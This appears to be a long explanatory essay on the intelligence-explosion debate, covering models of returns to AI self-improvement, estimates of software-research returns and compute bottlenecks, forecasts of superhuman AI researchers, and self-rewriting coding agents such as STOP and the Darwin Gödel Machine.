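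Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes, using the multiplication factor *k* from the nuclear pile. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because gains grow only as the logarithm of the work. For example, if 1,000 units of work yield 9.97 units of extra ability and the AI reinvests all of them, the yield rises only to 9.98. Millions of copies of a great mathematician would achieve little more than one copy would. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson.

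He called the third outcome an "intelligence explosion" and described it with another idea from nuclear physics. A pile is "prompt critical" if it can sustain itself without the delayed neutrons that slow its chain reaction. An AI would be prompt critical if it could keep improving through quick changes, such as rewriting software or renting more computers, without waiting for new chip factories. This improves on the 1998 model, which did not specify how long a round takes. An AI could be above the threshold when all changes are counted but below it when only the quick ones are, and it could then improve no faster than new factories could be built.

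### Evolution, chess and chips

Yudkowsky looked for evidence about these returns in human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees, and he thought the benefit was far more than fourfold. He inferred that large gains in intelligence don't require exponentially more effort, though he called his summary of the timescales "incredibly oversimplified". If he is right, the difficulty of increasing intelligence did not rise steeply up to the human level, but we can't learn from fossils how it rises above that level.

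When a chess program stays the same, exponentially more computing power brings only a steady rise in its Elo rating. Better software has raised ratings much more. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on about a fifth of that computing power. A lead of 500 points means odds of roughly 18 to 1, ignoring draws. This is good evidence that a program can have a lot of room for improvement on fixed hardware. But human programmers found the improvements, so it is not evidence that a chess program could have found them.

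Yudkowsky's third case was Moore's law. Intel had spent exponentially more on research to keep the trend going, but the power of its chips had grown faster than its spending, and its engineers' brains had not improved. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a graph of future computing power followed the same steady trend even after machines had a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two effects to cancel out so exactly. He thought the trend depended on the engineers, so it should speed up if they worked faster.

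This is the speed argument of 1996 in a more careful form, without the date at which computing power goes to infinity.

Yudkowsky concluded that no single law of returns fits all these cases, and that it was pointless to extrapolate from whichever one most resembled AI. He wanted each side to write down explicit curves relating effort to improvement, and to say which historical facts would prove them wrong. Someone who believes in logarithmic returns, for instance, would have to explain why human evolution did not slow almost to a stop. This was a better answer to Hanson's questions about evidence than Yudkowsky had given in 1998, but he left the question of returns as an open problem.

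### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the simplest formula of the three versions:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into a system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If people put in 20 units of effort a month and each unit of intelligence takes 5 units of effort, the system gains 4 units of intelligence a month.

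At first, people do nearly all the work of improving the system. The system contributes more as it becomes more intelligent, and after a point Bostrom called the crossover, it does most of the work itself. The crossover is different from the self-improvement threshold.

The equation gives very different results depending on recalcitrance. Suppose that at the crossover the system's intelligence is 1, that it contributes effort equal to its intelligence, and that people go on contributing 1. In Bostrom's main example, people working alone with constant effort would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. They would add one unit in the first 18 months, two in the next and four in the next, so each unit takes less effort than the last. Recalcitrance is then proportional to 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's intelligence, and the equation becomes

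d*I*/d*t* = *a*(1 + *I*) × *I*

with *a* equal to 0.0385 a month, the rate that gives a doubling in 18 months. If recalcitrance is constant instead, the final *I* disappears. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the equation has a division by *I* in its place. All three versions start at the same speed.

| Intelligence (1 at the crossover) | Falling recalcitrance | Constant recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance |
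|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 16 years |
| 100 | 17.7 months | 8.5 years | 206 years |
| 1,000 | Just under 18 months | 13.5 years | About 2,150 years |
| Infinite | 18 months | Never | Never |

With constant recalcitrance, growth soon becomes exponential. Once *I* is large, the human contribution hardly matters, so progress is proportional to intelligence, and intelligence doubles every 18 months. With falling recalcitrance, a system that is twice as intelligent improves four times as fast, so each doubling eventually takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's series of chip generations. With rising recalcitrance, the extra difficulty cancels the extra ability, and the system gains about one unit of intelligence every 26 months.

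Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff much more likely than a slow one. Such a takeoff required recalcitrance to be low around human level, and he gave several reasons why it might be. For example, a new human-level AI could quickly read a whole library, or its owners could buy it far more hardware. Programmers might also be missing just one insight, and finding it could greatly improve the system at once.

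Members of the reading group found these reasons weak. One asked why a human-level AI that could read very fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. This was a good prediction, since developers trained language models on much of the public internet long before the models could do most skilled work. They also bought enormous amounts of hardware. A missing insight is still possible, but that is true of any technology. Someone also complained that Bostrom never estimated where the crossover was, which makes it hard to judge how large a project would have to become before its AI did more of the work than everyone else.

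The equation also leaves out trade, which Hanson had stressed. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, adds it by letting an AI divide its effort between improving its own software and earning money to buy hardware. If hardware and software matter equally, the AI does best by spending half its effort on each, whatever the hardware costs. It therefore still depends on chip makers even if it writes all its own software. Hoffman also argues that one project will leave the others behind only if private self-improvement is the fastest way to progress. If buying other projects' improvements is faster, AI will advance along with the rest of the economy.

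### Thorstad's case: ideas get harder to find

Thorstad published his critique online in 2024. He accepts that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is a stronger claim than the one in Yudkowsky's four-step argument, which does not specify how fast intelligence will grow.

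Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. A famous model from 1960 fitted past population growth well and implied that the world's population would be infinite by 2026, but the actual figure is a little over eight billion. The warning is fair for predictions of growth towards infinity, but it has less force against the modest claim that research speeds up when AI adds to the number of researchers, since extra researchers normally have that effect.

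Thorstad's main argument is that research gets harder as it proceeds, like fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort behind Moore's law had to grow 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 to sustain the trend. Hanson had made a similar point about self-improving AI in 1998, without the measurements. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher, so AIs doing research will face it too.

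He is right about that, but rising difficulty slows progress only if it rises faster than research effort. His own figures for chips illustrate this. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, there were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, and each took roughly 14% more work than the last. If the researchers had been programs that ran twice as fast after each doubling, each doubling would have taken about 57% as long as the one before, and progress would have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting harder to find. Ord makes the general point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even in economic models with diminishing returns to research, growth can head towards infinity, because more efficient AI amounts to more AI labour. Economists have estimated *r* to try to find out whether software research behaves this way.

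The same figures weaken one of Thorstad's objections to Bostrom, who had cited Moore's law, combined with progress in software, as a rough precedent for falling recalcitrance. Thorstad replies that recalcitrance rose, because the effort behind Moore's law increased. But Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort per unit of improvement. Twenty-one doublings multiply capacity about two million times, so even with an 18-fold increase in effort, the effort per unit of added capacity fell by a factor of more than 100,000. By that definition, recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as Bostrom supposed. Thorstad's other objection, that a chip with twice the capacity does not make a computer twice as intelligent, is much harder to answer.

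### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If an AI could make nine-tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects a similar limit on self-improvement as a whole, since better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can quickly make all of them thousands of times more efficient.

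Yudkowsky had given the best reply to this objection in 2013. He argued that a heap of uranium does not push the control rod back out, but an intelligent system looks for ways around whatever is slowing it down. If one part of its program takes up most of the time, it will work on that part or find a design that does not need it. This argument is persuasive for software but much less so for factories. A fixed limit can also leave room for a great deal of change, because research at ten times the speed would fit a decade of progress into a year.

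Ord's analysis supports a version of Thorstad's objection. Improvement can approach infinity in a finite time only if each round's length shrinks towards zero, and some rounds have a minimum length, such as the time needed to train a new model. Ord therefore expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a steady exponential at machine speed, and then level off. This would rule out Bostrom's 18-month path to infinity but not a very rapid rise to superintelligence.

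Physical limits would end the process eventually. Thorstad notes that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, that densely packed chips overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But these limits apply to present-day chips, and Yudkowsky calculated that physics leaves far more room for improvement. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation gives off about a million times the minimum heat that physics requires. He inferred that a mind could in principle think a million times as fast as a person, and so do as much thinking in 21 hours as a person could do in the time between Socrates' birth and Turing's death.

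This answers the claim that physics forbids superintelligence, though a particular kind of AI might stop improving long before it reaches the physical limits. Ord lists several tighter limits, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information available in training data. Nobody knows whether all of these limits lie above the level of superintelligence.

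### Does more hardware mean more intelligence?

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

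Part of this depends on the choice of scale, since Elo ratings are logarithmic and show exponential growth in playing strength as a steady rise. Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his measures to propose one that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's "time horizon" is now at least one candidate. It measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on the time they take a skilled person, and it has grown exponentially or faster for several years. But Ord points out that this measure could go to infinity while the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job, so it can't settle the question either.

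A better reply is that extra hardware can run more copies of an AI, which adds to research even if no copy is more intelligent. Thorstad's argument therefore weakens Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which is about intelligence itself, more than it weakens the case for an explosion in the number and speed of AIs doing research.

Such an explosion might be enough. Chalmers imagined a system that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Even if its individual thoughts were no better than theirs, he considered it at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, though perhaps not as far as we are beyond mice. Vinge had doubted that any amount of speed would give a dog human insights. But human researchers reach new ideas when they have enough time, so speed should help an AI that starts at their level far more than one that starts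 well below it, as a seed AI does.

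## Economic models of software that speeds up its own development

Economists have recently begun to model an explosion in the number and speed of AI researchers. In their models, a company trains an AI that can do its researchers' jobs, runs many copies of it, and uses what the copies discover to build a better one. The AI does not have to edit its own source code for this to happen.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI took over AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. They replaced the self-improvement threshold with two conditions. AI must be able to do every task in AI research, and the returns to software research, *r*, must be above 1. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools around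 a model, so a company can improve it without waiting for new chip factories.

Their simplest example resembles the series of chip doublings from 1996, with work measured in research papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and in theory any number of doublings would fit into eight months. As with the chips, progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

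### Deriving the condition on r

Let *A* be the efficiency of the software, so that a company with a fixed stock of chips *C* can run *C* × *A* AI researchers. Let *E* be all the research effort so far. By definition, *r* is the number of times *A* doubles when *E* doubles, so in suitable units

*A* = *E*ʳ

Once AI does all the research, effort accumulates at a rate equal to the number of AI researchers:

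d*E*/d*t* = *C* × *A* = *C* × *E*ʳ

Dividing by *E* gives the percentage growth rate of research effort, *C* × *E*ʳ⁻¹, and efficiency grows *r* times as fast. If *r* is above 1, the growth rate therefore rises as research accumulates. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

To double *A*, the AIs must multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*). With *r* at 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work as the one before, so twice as many AIs need 1.35 times as long. With *r* at 3, each doubling takes only 1.26 times as much work, so twice as many AIs finish in 0.63 times as long. Eth and Davidson worked through both cases, starting with a doubling that takes a month.

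| Doubling of software | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |
| Total for all five | About 10 months | About 2.5 months |
| Total for infinitely many | Infinite | Under 3 months |

The last row assumes that *r* stays constant. But *r* must eventually fall, because any given set of chips has a best program it can run, and once that program is found, more research can't improve on it.

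Eth and Davidson call the case where *r* is below 1 a "fizzle", although the software still becomes 32 times as efficient in ten months. They think this is roughly comparable to the present yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware together. In the equation, the software never stops improving, however low *r* is, whereas in the 1998 model a constant gain per round below 1 brings the process to a halt. The nearest equivalent of Yudkowsky's threshold is therefore the condition that AI can do all the research, since improvement then continues without people. The value of *r* determines whether this leads to an explosion.

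Economists usually start from a slightly longer equation, which Ord uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It includes a number λ, which is at most 1, to account for researchers getting in each other's way, and a number β to account for ideas getting harder to find. With hardware fixed, progress is proportional to *A* raised to the power 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Eth and Davidson's *r* corresponds to λ divided by β, while Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent. Both definitions give 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ otherwise. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, *r* is 2 by Eth and Davidson's definition and 1.5 by Ord's.

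### Estimates of r

*r* can be estimated before research is automated, because the same definition applies to human researchers. If the efficiency of some kind of software doubles every 9 months while cumulative research on it doubles every 12.6 months, *r* is 12.6 divided by 9, or 1.4.

That is also the central estimate for computer vision, which Eth and Davidson took from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Epoch measured research by the number of people publishing in the field. Eth and Davidson also collected estimates for other kinds of software.

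| Field | Estimate of *r* | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (probably 0.8 to 2.4) | Measures the cost of training a system, not of running it |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 | Measures savings in data, not in computing power |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs did not use modern neural networks |
| Linear programming, a method of planning | 1.1 | Usually does not use neural networks |
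| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | Usually do not use neural networks |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Uses jobs and degrees in computing as the measure of research |

The table does not include language models, the most relevant kind of software. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of these models doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training and about four for running them. Their only source for *r* was a preliminary internal analysis from Epoch, which suggested a value at least as high as for vision.

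They then adjusted their estimates of *r*. Improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, multiply the gains from better training methods and might double *r*. New abilities, which measures of efficiency largely miss, might double it again. Their best guess was therefore 1 to 4. They lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers also had more computing power every year and might have made less progress with fixed hardware.

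The final range has 1 in the middle. The upward and downward adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move a typical estimate to the other side of 1. So the study gives good reasons to take an explosion seriously, but the data do not show that one would happen. Eth and Davidson put the probability of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all AI research, hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes. They thought an explosion more likely in practice because companies would keep buying chips.

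Later estimates are a little more favourable to an explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central values of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found in three subfields of AI. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson is also a co-author, so the paper is not an independent check on the Forethought study.

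The title of Ho and Whitfill's article for Epoch AI, "The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments", is a fair criticism of all these estimates. Research staff and computing power grew together for decades, so nobody can tell from that record how much progress the staff would have made if computing power had stayed constant.

### When people still do part of the work

The bottleneck that Thorstad described applies to research itself as long as AI can't do all of it. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI can do 95% of the tasks and the other 5% are essential, people can concentrate on that 5% and give it twenty times as much effort as before. Research can then go at most twenty times as fast as it does now, however many AIs there are. If the human share drops to 2.5%, the limit rises to forty times.

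The kind of progress the AIs make therefore matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models it with two numbers: how much more research AI does on each chip when technology improves by 1%, and how much the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. In the example above, efficiency gains alone give the company more copies but leave it stuck at twenty, while capability gains raise that limit. Eth and Davidson's *r* treats a new ability as some number of extra copies, which is reasonable once AI can do everything but misleading before then.

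An explosion may not require full automation. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and three economists found in a 2026 paper that an explosion is possible in principle despite such bottlenecks, if AI takes over tasks in both software and hardware research quickly enough. This condition is hard to assess because there is no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow the rest.

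*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two loops that the single number *r* combines. In the first, better algorithms change how easy it is to find further ones, whoever is looking. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, which then helps with the search. Only the second loop is new, and a shortage of human labour or computing power can weaken it. Chan and colleagues, citing a paper of the same title, concluded in September 2026 that AI's contribution to research was still too small to set off an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

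### Can researchers replace experiments?

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that a shortage of computing power could hold it back. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If AI suddenly supplied a million researchers but no new chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another, in this case research labour and computing power for experiments. If σ is above 1, more labour can always make up for a lack of computing power, for example through careful planning that avoids wasted experiments. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either input limits research, however much there is of the other. The table shows how much research gets done when labour grows and computing power stays fixed, with the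 two inputs starting out equally important.

| σ | Research with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times the labour | What *r* has to exceed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times as much | About 250,000 times as much | 1 |
| 1 | 32 times as much | 1,000 times as much | 2 |
| 0.5 | Twice as much | Twice as much | No value is enough while ideas get harder to find |

The last column applies the conditions that Whitfill and Wu derived for the three cases in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if each idea made the next easier to find, in which case a fixed number of human researchers would already be enough to cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, and the history of research is evidence against it.

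They then tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company reacted when computing power got cheaper compared with salaries. If a company buys much more computing power per employee, the two are probably substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on what they counted. When they counted computing power directly, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power easy to substitute for each other. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

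The answers conflict because each calculation became far cheaper over the decade, while an experiment as large as the largest models became more expensive. Those models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than salaries. The companies put a growing share of their money into computing power. This looks like a response to falling prices if the price is measured per calculation, but if it is measured per experiment, the companies look like they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

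The data are too limited to show which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and they estimated many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources. They also had no yearly figures for research computing. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, but the second estimate depends on variation in that number. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

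The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms let experiments use less computing power, so that a researcher might one day train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. The same hardware could then run more and more experiments. But if useful experiments have to be about as large as the latest models, this gain disappears, because companies use the same algorithms to make the latest models larger. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited evidence rules out an explosion if experiments have to grow with the largest models, and that nobody knows whether they have to.

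There is some evidence that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. An equally good method for all research would allow a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power, but by itself this would be a one-time gain. In Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolating from small experiments doesn't change the conditions for an explosion unless AI keeps getting better at it. That seems possible for a large and growing workforce of AI researchers, but it is another condition that would have to be met.

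Eth and Davidson also warn that *r* might turn out lower than any historical estimate if hardware were fixed. As computers grew, researchers kept reaching new scales at which nobody had yet looked for good algorithms, and they may have found the easy ones at each scale. With fixed hardware, they would have no new scales to explore.

### Training time and the length of a round

Even with enough computing power, a company has to wait for each new model to finish training, which can take three months or more. The derivation of *r* leaves out this wait because it assumes that every discovery improves the AI researchers immediately.

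Eth and Davidson think the wait for retraining would delay an explosion, not prevent it. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs would take less than eight months in total. At 90%, they would take less than twenty months. Companies could also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by giving it better tools or a short period of extra training. Davidson's rough model suggests that retraining would make the transition from the first fully automated research to strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long.

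This calculation works only if the training runs keep getting shorter forever, and Ord proves that a condition like this is unavoidable. He treats self-improvement as a series of separate rounds and asks under what conditions it can reach infinity by a definite date. The lengths of the rounds have to add up to a finite time, and the gains have to add up to an infinite amount. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.

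Exceeding one requirement does not make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on, their total length grows without limit. Growth then never reaches infinity in finite time, even if the AI improves by an astronomical factor in every round. If round *n* instead takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> months, which is barely shorter, the total is about 101 months. Growth then reaches infinity within that time, even if the gains are as small as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

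A minimum length for each round would rule out infinite growth in a finite time but still allow very fast growth. Suppose that in the 75% example no training run can take less than a week. The runs would reach that limit after eight rounds, or about seven months, and would then continue at one a week. If each round doubled the software's efficiency, that would be 52 doublings a year, far more than any real software could sustain.

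Ord concludes from this result that a measured value of *r* above 1 is only limited evidence that an explosion is under way, and that a value below 1 is only limited evidence against one. For example, if AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the simple equation with *r* above 1 would seem to fit, and it would predict infinite growth by some date. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would never become infinite. Ord suggests that companies should report how long their rounds take, which is sensible because they can look that up, unlike *r*.

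### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a model of this kind to forecast dates. The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. When they published it, Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but they thought a later date was more likely than not.

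The group defines most of the milestones in its later forecasts by what a company or an expert would lose in a comparison with AI.

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI |
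| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work |

Between the first two milestones, AI has to acquire what the group calls research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. After that, the main question in the model is whether the AI speeds up its own improvement.

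The forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

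Until the summer the group had relied on METR's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that this had huge weaknesses, since nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder. They came to prefer a measure of how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5, and the method extrapolates how quickly that extra speed doubles. This is closer to what the Automated Coder milestone is about, but it depends on people judging their own productivity.

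The largest change came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who then expected the earliest arrival in the group, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

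Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which more productive employees don't supply. By their reckoning, this speedup put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

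They then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that goes with each point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
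| Use a simple model of Davidson's, assuming that a software explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods start from METR's estimate or from figures about the same company. The group's own model had also given at most a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. METR's range is so wide that either the estimate or the model could be wrong. The group concluded that the model was wrong and looked for its faults, but the mismatch is also some reason to suspect that the true figure is nearer the bottom of METR's range.

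*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), published twelve days later, makes two objections. One is that Anthropic may have sped up largely because it had more computing power for experiments. METR had found that faster growth in computing power for training was not a big part of the explanation, but computing power for experiments is separate. If Tadepalli is right, AI contributed less than 1.7, and the dispute over whether researchers can replace experiments directly affects this forecast.

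The other objection concerns the step after the Superhuman AI Researcher. METR's evidence is about AI research, where a program can often test an idea and get a clear result within hours. Other work may require data that companies can't collect quickly, or judgements that nobody can easily grade. If someone thought before November that AI would get stuck on such work, METR's evidence shouldn't change their mind. This objection seems right, and it means the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher is considerably better supported than the one for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

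### The Automated Coder and the seed AI

The first of these milestones, the Automated Coder, resembles the seed AI of 1998 in that coding ability comes first. Yudkowsky expected that a program could become a better programmer than its makers while it was still behind them in most other ways. Similarly, an Automated Coder could meet the AI Futures Project's definition even if it were a poor judge of research.

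A seed AI was supposed to understand its own architecture, and Yudkowsky guessed that reaching this understanding would be the last serious bottleneck. An Automated Coder doesn't have to know what makes a model intelligent. It writes the code that trains and runs models, but most of a language model's ability lies in the billions of numbers that training produces rather than in that code. On Yudkowsky's 2002 scale for who does the work, it could be the AI that maintains most of the system while people supply every important idea. Without those people, it might keep tidying the code but never train a better model.

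The Superhuman AI Researcher is therefore closer to his threshold, but it is a far more demanding starting point than he had in mind, because it has to be better at designing AI than the world's best human researchers working together. It is almost the machine Good started from in 1965, except that it has to surpass people only in research. People would still not have to design a superintelligence themselves, but they would first have to build the best AI researcher in the world, with whatever help the Automated Coder could give them.

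## Evidence from programs that rewrite code and from AI doing AI research

Eurisko could edit its own code, but most of those edits introduced bugs. Later self-modifying programs have faced the same difficulty, so each needs a way to check that a change is an improvement before keeping it.

### From proof to testing

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which dates from 2003, has the strictest test for rewrites. His *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms, statements it takes as true, about its hardware, its own code and whatever its makers know about the outside world. It also has a goal, which is a number to maximise, and a proof searcher. Schmidhuber explains in *2006* (2007), his outlook on the history and future of AI, that the searcher goes through pairs of proofs and programs until it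 finds a proof that running the paired program would raise that number.

The proof has to show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for another one, not just that the new code is better than the old. Schmidhuber could therefore show that the machine never gets stuck on a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

But a Gödel machine's guarantee covers only benefits it can prove, which excludes most of what AI researchers do. Nobody can prove that a new training method will produce a better language model, so researchers train one model with it and one without and compare them. People often find improvements they can't prove, and a Gödel machine would have to ignore them. Schmidhuber claims in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't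 find one either, but this is true only of provable improvements.

The idea had no workable implementation until language models could write code, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), and the most successful versions replaced proof with testing. An early example, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), starts from a "seed improver", a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. Because the seed improver is itself code, it can work on itself. This produces a new improver, which does the same in the next round.

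The system scores an improver by how much it improves other programs, on the assumption that a program good at improving code in general will also be good at improving itself. Starting with the same seed improver, average results rose over several rounds when the language model was GPT-4 and fell when it was the weaker GPT-3.5. Whether the program got better at improving itself therefore depended on the language model, which it could not change.

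### What the programs of 2025 and 2026 can change

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that does something similar with a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run tests. The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks some of them, has each write a modified version of itself, and tests the new versions on programming problems. It keeps any version that still works, even a mediocre one, because a mediocre agent can have much better descendants.

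Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. Results were worse when the original agent wrote all the modifications, so the agents had become better at improving agents, which Eurisko's edits to its main control loop never achieved.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's 50% on SWE-bench is less impressive given that Anthropic had already reported 49% using the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools its engineers wrote by hand. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the Darwin Gödel Machine's comes from a smaller sample of problems. The machine had started from a very simple agent and reached roughly the level of good human work. In the month the paper appeared, Anthropic reported over 70% for a newly trained model.

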